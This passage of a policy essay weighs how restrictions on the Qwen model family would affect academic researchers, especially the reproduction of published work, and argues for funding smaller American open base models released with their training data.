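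Restrictions on Qwen would most affect groups with little computing power, because groups that can train their own models need it least. The effect would be limited, since Olmo, Gemma and Llama are also free and run on the same hardware. A student barred from using Qwen would mostly lose its stronger mathematical performance and the ability to compare results with earlier papers that used it.

The damage to checking published work would be harder to repair. In Dunivin's count, 3,544 papers from 2026 used Qwen and no other model family. A researcher who could not run Qwen could test whether their claims hold on another model but could not repeat the original experiments. Wu and colleagues found memorised test questions by running Qwen, and Hochlehnert and colleagues corrected inflated gains also by running it. Any broad ban would therefore need to exempt more than security research.

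Funding alternatives to Chinese base models avoids this problem, and people on both sides can support it. The first heading in the House committees' recommendations is "Build the American Alternative." Universities would benefit most from base models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that match Qwen at mathematics and are released with their training data. The newest American release that Zhou describes, Reflection AI's Beam, has 501 billion parameters, which would take up about a terabyte of memory.
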